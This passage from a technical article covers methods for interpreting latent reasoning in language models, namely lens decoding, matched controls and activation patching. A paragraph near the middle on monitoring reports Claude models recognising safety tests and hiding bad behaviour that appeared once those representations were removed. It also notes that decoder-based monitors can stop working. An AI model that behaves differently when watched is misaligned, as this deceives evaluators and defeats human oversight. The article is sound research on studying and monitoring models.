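If the swap doesn't change an answer, the answer may not depend on the language at all, or it may depend on another representation of the language that the swap leaves intact. The second explanation is plausible because, when Gurnee and colleagues extracted vectors for a range of concepts, the part built from lens directions accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. That part had the larger effect when the model was asked to think of an item from a category and name it. The substituted item was among the model's five likeliest answers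 in 59% of trials after a swap along that part, but in only 5% after a swap along the rest of the vector. Other tasks could still rely on the rest.

Whether a model seems to use a value can also depend on which part of its output someone checks. In another experiment, the team told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its vectors, and added the direction for "lightning" while the model read the message. The model mentioned lightning only when it reached the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. Someone who checked only the earlier words would have concluded that the model was not using the concept. A claim that a model uses an 8 should therefore specify which output the 8 affects.

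### Latent reasoning against matched controls

Ravichander and colleagues trained some models on data where tense could help and others on data where it could not, then compared them. For latent reasoning, the corresponding control is a model trained in the same way but without the mechanism thought to explain the finding. Aswal and colleagues trained several such controls. One uses blank tokens and follows Coconut's schedule but feeds nothing back. Another, labelled "mixed stages" in the table, keeps the feedback but disrupts the schedule by drawing about 30% of its training updates from the wrong stage. They also tested models trained only to write out their steps, and models with no training on the task.

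A hit in the table means the tokens decoded from a final-layer vector include an intermediate result from the reference solution. The rates cover all seven vectors, and the accuracies are on GSM8k before and after removing the latent positions.

| Model | GPT-2: hits | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama 3.2 1B: hits | Llama 3.2 1B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% → 25.6% | 30.2% | 44.6% → 23.5% |
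| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% → 7.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 42.1% | 30.8% → 39.1% | 9.0% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
| Blank tokens | 62.1% | 26.4% → 21.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% → 3.9% |
| Written steps only | 28.2% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 53.3% |
| No task training | 0.4% | 1.4% | 30.7% | 7.7% |

Among the GPT-2 models with latent positions, the one with blank tokens has the most readable vectors and the lowest accuracy. The contrast is stronger in Llama, where the most accurate latent model has a hit rate of 9%. Llama with no task training gets as many hits as CODI, so even a 30% hit rate on that model needn't reflect anything learned from the task.

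However, pooling understates CODI's hit rate at its readable positions. Its GPT-2 version alternates between positions with hit rates of 70% to 75% and positions at about 0.5%, while the control, the blank-token model, stays between 59% and 66% throughout. CODI therefore does better than the control at its readable positions. The comparison still shows that a model can reach a high hit rate without any feedback, but it doesn't show that feedback has no effect on what is readable.

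Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the results appear in order by checking whether each vector matches the step with the same number. The match rate fell steeply along the sequence in every model, which they take as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. This test is too strict for CODI. In Walt's walking problem, the first vector decodes to the first result and the third vector to the second result, with punctuation between them. The results are in order, but the test would count the second result as a miss. CODI's match rates of 0.1% at the second vector and 15.3% at the third fit this spacing.

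The controls also weaken a claim about search. On ProsQA, Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's latent thoughts as holding several possible next steps in a network of categories and gradually narrowing them down. To test this, Aswal and colleagues stopped the models after a given number of latent positions and measured the probability of each candidate category. After four positions, a candidate on the right path ranked first in 92.9% of problems for Coconut and 97.3% for the blank-token model. The version with mixed stages showed the reverse trend, falling from 90.7% to 70.9%. Since that version has the same feedback as Coconut, the pattern seems to come from the training schedule.

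The blank-token model may well still use its decoded intermediate results, since later positions can access them through attention. A matched control doesn't rule this out, because it tests what causes a pattern, not whether the model uses the values.

### What the controls imply for full maps

These controls cover only final-layer decoding. Decoding every layer would almost certainly reveal intermediate values in the blank-token model too, because its final-layer vectors contain the right numbers, which its layers must have computed or retrieved. An 8 decoded from the middle layers of a CODI model is therefore no better evidence for feedback than an 8 decoded from the last layer.

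The lowest layers could be more revealing. In Coconut, the vector that enters a latent position varies with the problem and may already decode to 30. In the control, the same vector enters that position for every problem, so nothing there can depend on the problem until the first layer's attention brings in information from earlier positions. If the feedback carries numbers, the two maps should differ most in the lowest layers. The logit lens could test this on GPT-2, where fed-back vectors remain readable before the first layer, although CODI's extra network might obscure the effect.

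A fair comparison would subtract the control's hit rate from the model's in each cell, using the same lens and the same problems. It would also need several training runs of each model, because two separately trained networks will differ somewhere on an 84-cell map by chance.

### Whether the model needs its latent thoughts at all

If a model gives the same answer without its latent thoughts, a value decoded from them is unlikely to be necessary for that answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by inserting the closing marker early, after zero to five of the usual six thoughts. They recorded when the model first gave the answer it would give after all six, and when its answer stopped changing. In one example, the answer first matched after two thoughts and stopped changing after four.

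On two logic tasks, the latent models' answers were almost always stable from the start. Models that write out their reasoning still needed 47% to 98% of their steps on these tasks, so the questions aren't too easy for reasoning to matter. On arithmetic, every latent model needed some of its thoughts, though a smaller share than the models that write out their steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore restricted their decoding experiments to arithmetic, and they recommend checking that a task requires latent thoughts before interpreting them.

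Aswal and colleagues got consistent results when they removed CODI's latent thoughts. On the logic task, accuracy was 80.0% both with and without them. On arithmetic, removing them lowered accuracy from 41.8% to 25.6%. A CODI model's latent thoughts can therefore affect accuracy on one task and not on another, even when the decoder and the training method are the same.

A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret than the lack of one. In Llama, removing the latent positions lowered the blank-token model's accuracy by about 23 points, slightly more than it lowered Coconut's, although the blank tokens carry nothing from one position to the next. The model may use the extra positions for computation, or accuracy may fall just because the model never saw the new format in training. The GPT-2 model with mixed stages improved by 8 points without its thoughts, perhaps because its training had included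 problems with fewer thoughts. *The Weight of Silence* reports a more extreme case in chess. Adding noise to the latent thoughts was as harmless as replacing them, but setting them to exactly zero cut the share of legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after. This collapse reflects the model's poor handling of a vector of zeros rather than lost information.

Cywinski and colleagues avoided the unfamiliar format by training a single Llama model to answer directly, write out its steps or use latent thoughts, depending on the markers in the prompt. It solved 36.7% of GSM8k problems directly, 41.6% with latent thoughts and 42.1% with written steps. On MultiArith, another arithmetic set, latent thoughts raised the model's score from 67.8% to 83.3%.

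The measured gain from latent reasoning depends heavily on the baseline. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Llama version of CODI scored 56.0% on GSM8k, 26 points above a separate model trained only to answer directly. Cywinski and colleagues' model gained only 5 points over a baseline with shared weights, in which the same model answers directly. The models differ in other ways too, but much of the larger gap probably comes from training on written solutions, which the separate baseline never saw. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe used shared weights on the logic tasks, Coconut's advantage over answering directly disappeared and CODI's shrank to 0.4 points or less.

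A gain of 5 points also means the model can probably solve most of these problems without latent thoughts. An 8 decoded from a thought on one of those problems may be redundant, even if the same thought is essential on a harder one. Removing the thoughts shows only what the model can do without them. The model might still rely on them when it has them and solve the problem another way when it doesn't. This is why Aswal and colleagues describe the thoughts' influence as a matter of degree and then trace it inside the network.

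### Values the model uses but the decoder misses

Conversely, a model can use a value even when the map doesn't show it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top ten tokens. When they asked what part of speech would come next, the label appeared at three positions in the same passage. They got a similar result with the past tense. The model had to be sensitive to the property in both cases to answer correctly, but the lens showed the property's name only when the model had to give that name as its answer.

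Line length behaves similarly. A model that continues a text with lines of fixed width needs to track their length to know where to break, and Gurnee and colleagues include line length among the low-level information that language models represent. In one test, they told the model to count the characters in each line silently. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens showed "lines" and "length" in earlier layers and then "forty", along with nearby numbers such as 39 and 41. Without the instruction, the lens almost never showed the count, so someone who applied it to every layer while the model was simply reading would probably have found no line length.

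The lens detects words the model is disposed to say, so it can miss quantities that the model uses but is not disposed to say. A latent thought could contain an 8 that the model uses and the lens misses. A probe trained on line lengths might find what the lens misses, but it would bring back the risk that the probe, rather than the model, does the counting. Probes can also miss useful information. In BERT, for example, part of speech mattered at layer 3 but was readable only much later.

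### What decoding is still good for

Few researchers treat a decoded 8 as proof. They use it to decide where to look. A map with 84 cells takes seconds to compute, while testing every cell and every combination of cells by intervention takes far longer. If the 8 appears in five cells, those five are a sensible place to start. Aswal and colleagues accept that researchers can use readable directions to form hypotheses about which quantities a model computes with, then test those hypotheses with interventions. They also cite a case where the Jacobian lens suggested a strategy that interventions on the same directions failed to support. The search also needs to go beyond the readable cells, because the line-length and adjective tests show that the important ones may be blank.

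The case for decoding is stronger for monitoring than for explaining the model, because monitoring only requires readings that correlate with the behaviour to be caught. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could find a verified chain of steps for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, so a missing chain is a useful warning sign even if the model never uses the decoded numbers. Ravichander and colleagues similarly note that probes can show what information is available to whatever system uses the vectors next, regardless of how that information got there.

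Such a monitor relies on a correlation that can change when the model or its tasks change. If a decoded value is an unused by-product, further training can remove it without affecting the model's behaviour, and the monitor will then stop detecting behaviour that continues. Training is less likely to remove a value the model uses, although the model could still move it to a form the decoder can't read. This is a good reason to base monitors on readings that have passed an intervention test. In safety evaluations of Claude models, for example, the Jacobian lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved badly in ways it had previously concealed.

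## Testing by intervention where a value is computed and used

### Patching the team problem

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ only in what the researcher wants to trace. In the team problem, 3 members recruit 5 more, each of the 8 then recruits 2 people, and the answer is 24. A second prompt can tell the same story with 4 starting members. This changes the intermediate values from 8 and 16 to 9 and 18, and the answer to 27. The researcher then takes four steps:

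1. Run the model on the 3-member prompt and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on the 4-member prompt and record the output.
3. Run the 4-member prompt again, replace the vector at one layer and position with the saved one, and let the model recompute everything that depends on it.
4. Compare this output with the outputs of the two ordinary runs, then repeat for other layers and positions.

A patch can only show how a model handles the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in vectors from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching in vectors from an Italian translation locates the parts that represent the language. Changing the 3 to a 4 keeps the story and the operations the same, so any effect should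 come from the numbers.

Aswal and colleagues measure the effect with a recovery score:

recovery = 1 − D(patched) / D(corrupted).

The clean run uses the 3-member prompt, the corrupted run uses the 4-member prompt, and the patched run is the corrupted run with one clean vector inserted. D is the KL divergence between the clean run's answer probabilities and those of the corrupted or patched run, averaged over the words of the answer. A score of 1 means the patch restored the clean output, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative score means it moved the output further from the clean one. The table shows an example calculation with invented probabilities.

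| Run | "24" | "27" | Anything else | D | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 5% | 90% | 5% | 2.46 | 0 |
| Patch A | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Patch B | 20% | 75% | 5% | 1.22 | 0.50 |

For patch A, D is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.35) = 0.27, and the score is 1 − 0.27/2.46 = 0.89. Patch B scores 0.50 even though the model would still answer 27. A recovery of one half therefore doesn't mean the patch changed half the answers, so it makes sense to also report how often the answer changed.

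The direction of the patch also matters. The score above measures whether a clean vector can restore the clean output in a corrupted run. The reverse experiment tests whether a corrupted vector breaks the output of a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. Suppose the model keeps the 8 and the 16 in different places and adds them at the end. Restoring only the 16 in the 4-member run gives 9 + 16 = 25, and restoring only the 8 gives 8 + 18 = 26, so neither patch restores 24. But corrupting either one in the clean run changes the 24, so the reverse experiment finds both. If the model instead keeps duplicate copies of a value and either copy is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one changes nothing.

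### Decoding, then patching, in a CODI model

Cywinski and colleagues followed their decoding with this kind of test. They wrote 20 templates for three-step problems, filled them with numbers from 1 to 10, and used 1,000 prompts in most experiments. The logit lens had shown the two intermediate values at the third and fifth latent vectors, with high probabilities even for problems the model got wrong. Those probabilities therefore didn't show whether the answer depended on the values.

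The team overwrote one latent vector at a time with an average taken from other prompts. When those prompts had the same intermediate values, accuracy did not change. When they had different values, accuracy fell noticeably at the third and fifth vectors. Both patches replace an ordinary vector with an average, so any general disruption should be similar, and the difference in accuracy must come from the values.

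At the remaining positions, neither average did any harm. Even random vectors were harmless at the last two positions, which suggests that the model makes little use of them after it has processed the second value. In tests with different numbers of latent steps, accuracy was highest with five, although the model had always trained with six.

A fall in accuracy doesn't show that the model calculates with the replacement value, so the next experiment tested this by overwriting the fifth vector with an average for a different second value. In the team problem, replacing the 16 with an 18 should give 8 + 18 = 26. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than it did without a patch or with a random vector, whether the average came from the same template or from others. The success rate was still not very high. Cywinski and colleagues point out that they changed only one vector, while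 the prompt still pointed to the original answer. They had also seen signs that the model partly works out the intermediate values and the answer while reading the prompt, which would give it another way to reach 24.

Their last experiment removed that alternative. For each template, they averaged the model's vectors for the prompt over 50 versions with different numbers. This kept the structure of the problem but blurred the numbers, and the model almost never answered correctly. Inserting the original latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% for unaltered prompts. Inserting averages from other prompts with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but averages from prompts with different values did not improve accuracy. The intermediate values therefore seem to account for most of what these vectors contribute.

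However, 20% is only slightly more than a third of 55%. The last step of the team problem only adds the 8 to the 16, so two intact latent vectors should be enough to get 24. Either the model usually relies on the prompt as well, or the blurred prompt disrupts the final step.

These experiments show that the model uses the values, but not which layers compute them. Most of the patches replaced a latent vector after it had passed through every layer. One variant also replaced the residual stream at all layers of the fifth position, and it too produced the predicted answers, but because it replaced all the layers at once, it can't show what each one contributed.

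### Swapping one concept for another

Replacing a whole vector replaces everything in it, including information that has nothing to do with the 8. The concept swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* change much less. For a source word s and a target word t, the Jacobian lens supplies two directions, v_s and v_t, which become the columns of a matrix V. The swap turns a vector h into h′:

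c = V⁺h, and h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, finds how much of each direction h contains, and σ swaps the two amounts. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the directions usually overlap. For example, take v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (5.6, 0.8, 2). Here h is 5 v_s + 1 v_t + (0, 0, 2), so c = (5, 1). Taking the dot product of h with each direction would instead give 5.6 and 4, which overstates both amounts. The swap gives 1 v_s + 5 v_t + (0, 0, 2) = (4, 4, 2).

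When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the intermediate concept "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-step questions, replacing each intermediate concept with another chosen at random from the same category. The answer implied by the new concept became the model's top output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

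Swaps of the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so they probably don't work by carrying part of the answer.

The team also checked whether the lens directions matter more than the rest of the representation. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the model's vectors over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts to get a probe direction. They split this direction into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. The table gives the results of swaps on 90 two-step questions.

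| What the swap exchanged | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The two words' lens directions | 60% |
| The lens part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens readings held fixed | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers held the amounts along the concept's lens directions at their values from an unaltered run. The effect of the remainder then almost disappeared, so it seems to work mainly by leading later layers to rebuild the part that the lens can read. A map of probe accuracy can therefore be misleading, since a probe can get most of its signal from a part of the representation that has little direct effect on the answer.

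Swaps along lens directions are less reliable for numbers. In another experiment, the team applied one swap to several questions about the same concept. The swap worked in 42 of 48 trials on countries and in none of 48 on number words, such as "five". The model may handle small numbers outside the part of its representation that the lens can read, or represent them along directions other than those for the number words. But when the model had to report the length of a line of text, a swap from the forties to the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65.

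A failed lens swap from 8 to 9 is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the 8. Averages from other prompts are safer for arithmetic, since they worked both in CODI and on the 21 and 42 in Opus 4.5's sum.

### Tracing recovery through the layers

Aswal and colleagues applied the recovery score to whole layers and positions in their Coconut and CODI models and in two of their controls, the blank-token model and the mixed-stages version of Coconut. For each problem, they ran a partner problem with a different answer and inserted clean vectors one layer at a time, at either a single position or a group of positions. The partners were other problems from the data set, not the same story with one number changed, so the scores reflect every difference between the two problems, not only their intermediate values.

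On the logic task, restoring the question recovered most of the clean output, while restoring latent thoughts recovered almost none of it. The arithmetic results were different. The scores below follow from the average divergences that Aswal and colleagues report for the GPT-2 models.

| Model | All question positions | First thought | Sixth thought | All thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
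| Coconut, mixed stages | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| CODI | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Blank tokens | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

For CODI, for example, the average divergence was 10.542 in the corrupted run and 5.449 with all the thoughts restored, a reduction of 48%. In the two Coconut models, the thoughts can outweigh a question that points to a different answer. Aswal and colleagues say the same of CODI, but by these averages its question has more influence than its thoughts.

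CODI's recovery scores for single thoughts don't alternate the way its decoded numbers do. Each of the first five thoughts scores between 0.21 and 0.23, whether or not a number is readable there. This may be because a position with an unreadable output can still receive a readable number as its input. Patching only the readable cells would have missed about half of the positions that matter.

The six separate scores add up to 1.15, far more than the 0.48 for all six together. Much of what they restore must therefore overlap, as we would expect if several positions carry the same information.

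Aswal and colleagues report that restoring all the thoughts gave the best recovery at every layer in Coconut, its mixed-stages version and CODI, but only in the later layers of the blank-token model. This difference fits how the models work, because fed-back vectors, unlike blank tokens, can carry information about the problem from the lowest layers up.

### Directions that affect the answer

A latent thought in GPT-2 has 768 entries, and most changes to it may be irrelevant to the answer. To find the ones that matter, Aswal and colleagues calculated how the model's error on the correct answer would respond to a small change in each entry. They collected these gradients over many problems and kept the few directions that accounted for 95% of their squared size. With those directions as the columns of a matrix B, they rescaled that part of each thought:

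h′ = h + (α − 1) B Bᵀh.

Setting α to 0 deletes the part, a value of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a value of 2 doubles it. If the thought were (3, 4) and only the first direction mattered, the results would be (0, 4), (3, 4) and (6, 4), respectively. The control applied the same scaling to an equal number of random directions.

| GPT-2 model, arithmetic | Unaltered | Selected directions deleted | Random directions deleted | No thoughts at all |
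|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 9.2% | 34.6% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 30.8% | 9.9% | 28.9% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 25.6% |
| Blank tokens | 26.4% | 23.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

In Coconut, deleting an average of 127 directions did nearly as much damage as removing the thoughts entirely. The mixed-stages model does better without its thoughts, but damaging them cuts its accuracy by two thirds. The model evidently relies on the thoughts when it has them, which removing them could not have shown.

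In CODI, the number of selected directions alternates between high and low across successive vectors. Starting at the opening marker, the numbers are 51, 14, 64, 18, 57 and 13. The vectors with readable results have the larger numbers, so the answer seems to be sensitive to more aspects of a readable vector than of an unreadable one.

Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree, and that asking whether a model uses or bypasses them is too simple. The partial recovery scores and the mixed-stages model support this. The evidence from the logic task is weaker. Deleting the selected directions in that task had no effect, but multiplying them by 100 changed 34% of Coconut's answers and 49% of the blank-token model's, compared with about 1% for random directions. Doubling the selected directions changed 0% and 0.2%. The thoughts can therefore influence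 these answers, but only at strengths the models never produce.

On arithmetic, strong amplification doesn't show that the selected directions matter more than random ones. Multiplying the selected directions by 100 changed 40% of CODI's answers, while amplifying random directions equally changed 94%. At 1.5 times normal strength, the selected directions had the larger effect, changing 18% of answers compared with 8% for random directions. The smaller amplification is the more informative test because it keeps the model's vectors close to their usual values.

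### Why a successful patch doesn't locate the computation

Suppose the feed-forward network in layer 4 forms the 8 at the word "members", and a head in layer 7 copies it to the last position. A patch at "members" then succeeds after layers 4, 5 and 6, although layers 5 and 6 did not help produce the 8. A patch at the last position succeeds from layer 7 onwards, although the model did not add the 3 to the 5 at that position. Both patches succeed because replacing a vector also replaces the results of all the earlier computation that contributed to it. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about restoring a component in a high layer, which has already received clean input from every layer below.

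In the extreme case, a patch only transfers the finished answer. In three of Aswal and colleagues' Llama models, restoring the marker that closes the latent stretch gave recovery scores of 0.73 to 0.88 on arithmetic, mainly in the later layers. The model may have nearly finished its calculation by then, so these scores provide little evidence about the earlier steps.

The lowest layer at which a patch succeeds is more informative, but it shows only by which layer the value has reached that position. The model may have computed the 8 there, or attention may have copied it from another position. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher can patch the attention and feed-forward outputs separately. Replacing only the feed-forward output of layer 4 leaves the lower layers' contributions unchanged.

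It helps to take the patch from a problem in which both numbers differ, such as a team of 6 that recruits 3. The sum is now 9, and every kind of content leads to a different answer. (The final answer is three times the sum, because each member recruits two more.)

| What the patch brings in | Resulting sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 3 + 5 = 8 | 24 |
| Only the first number | 6 + 5 = 11 | 33 |
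| Only the second number | 3 + 3 = 6 | 18 |
| The sum, or both numbers | 9 | 27 |

If patches to the attention outputs give 33 and 18, and a patch to the feed-forward output in layer 4 gives 27, then attention probably brought in the two numbers and the feed-forward network added them. If one attention head's output gives 27 by itself, the head may have copied a finished sum from another position, and that position has to be tested next. The method can't always show where the addition happened, because one component might carry both numbers without adding them.

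Aswal and colleagues also patched attention and feed-forward outputs separately. On arithmetic, patching either one gave much the same results as patching the whole stream. On the logic task, the thoughts had shown no effect under whole-stream patching, but they had a small effect under separate patching, most clearly through attention. The partner problems differ in too many ways to produce predictions like those in the table, so the results don't show where the models do their arithmetic.

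An ordinary patch also affects everything above it, which can hide how components work together. Component A may influence the answer through B, or it may do so directly while B only strengthens or weakens the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to tell these apart. It sends A's replaced output to only one chosen component, while everything else receives A's original output. If the answer changes when only the final output receives the replacement, A has a direct effect that doesn't need B.

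### Objections to the evidence from patching

A patched vector may be unlike any the model produces on its own, so the model's response to it may also be untypical. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a patched vector divergent if it lies outside the set of vectors that natural inputs of the intended kind produce. Such a vector can activate a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under the intervention. Suppose a unit responds only when an entry exceeds 10, and that entry never exceeds 5 in normal use. Multiplying the entry by 100 would switch the unit on and might change the answer, even though the unit plays no part in ordinary reasoning. Aswal and colleagues suspect something like this happened in a Llama model whose answers on the logic task barely changed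 until amplification reached 100.

Averages can be unnatural too. If a model arranged the vectors for different numbers around a circle, their average would be the centre, which represents no number. The averages of Cywinski and colleagues are less prone to this problem because each combines prompts with the same intermediate value. Patching in an average for the same value did no harm, which suggests that the model could use it. Vectors from a single run avoid averaging, but inserting one into a different context can still create a combination new to the model.

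Backup circuits can pose the opposite problem by hiding a component that normally matters. In some models, when a researcher disables an attention head, another head that is normally idle takes over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that added 10 to the score for "24" would lower the score by only 3, and the answer might not change. Replacing the 8 with a 9 is less likely to trigger a backup than deleting the 8, because the later layers still receive a usable number. But replacement doesn't help if the model already had a second copy of the 8.

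A correct prediction can also fit several explanations. If changing the 8 to a 9 produces 27, the model may have computed 9 × 2 = 18 and then 9 + 18, or it may have computed 9 × 3 without forming an 18. Replacing the 16 with an 18 while keeping the 8 distinguishes the two. A model that adds the two values should output 26, and one that triples the 8 should still output 24. Aswal and colleagues accept this limitation in their own work, treating influence on behaviour as necessary evidence for a mechanism but not as proof of one.

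All of these results cover only the prompts the researcher used. A model could do the addition in one layer when a problem mentions teams and in another when it mentions crosswords.

### From a map to a claim

Suppose a map of a CODI model shows an 8 from layer 9 upwards at the second latent position, where the team problem's first result is usually readable. The claims to test are that layer 9's feed-forward network adds the 3 and the 5 at that position, and that the model uses the sum to reach 24.

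1. **Check the reading.** Search new problems for the correct sum and for a control value that plays no part in them, using the same layers and positions. If the control turns up about as often, there is no reading to explain. If a matched control without feedback shows the sum just as often, the researcher can't credit the feedback with producing it, but the rest of the claim may still be true.

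2. **Change the value.** Replace the vector after layer 9 with an average from problems whose sum is also 8, then with one from problems whose sum is 9. The claim predicts 24 and 27. If both averages spoil the answer equally, the patch is only disrupting the model. If the second gives some other number consistently, the vector matters but the claim is wrong about what it contains.

3. **Look for copies.** If the answer stays at 24, replace the 8 at every position where it might be, including positions where no decoder finds it. A single failed patch proves little, as Liang and Pan's small model showed. If the answer still doesn't change, and the same patches do work on a problem where the value is known to matter, the claim that the model uses these 8s fails.

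4. **Find where the sum forms.** Patch the attention and feed-forward outputs separately at layer 9 and below, using the problem with 6 members and 3 recruits. The claim predicts 27 from the feed-forward output in layer 9, and 33 or 18 from the attention outputs that bring in the numbers. It fails if an attention output brings in a finished sum, or if a feed-forward network in a lower layer already gives 27.

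5. **Trace the route to the answer.** Replace only the vector that the model feeds back, then only the keys and values that later positions read by attention. If the first patch leaves 24 and the second gives 27, the model does use the sum, but any claim that it travels in the latent thought is false.

6. **Test the next step.** Replace the 16 with an 18 at the position where the second result is readable. An answer of 26 supports the account in which the model adds 8 and 16. If the answer stays at 24 even after a search for copies, the model may be tripling the 8, and the claim can't include the 16.

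7. **Try other problems.** Repeat the tests with new stories, new numbers and a separately trained model, without choosing the layers again. If layer 9 works only for the team problem, the claim has to be limited to that problem. If the layer changes from one trained model to the next, it describes one set of weights and not how CODI models generally add.
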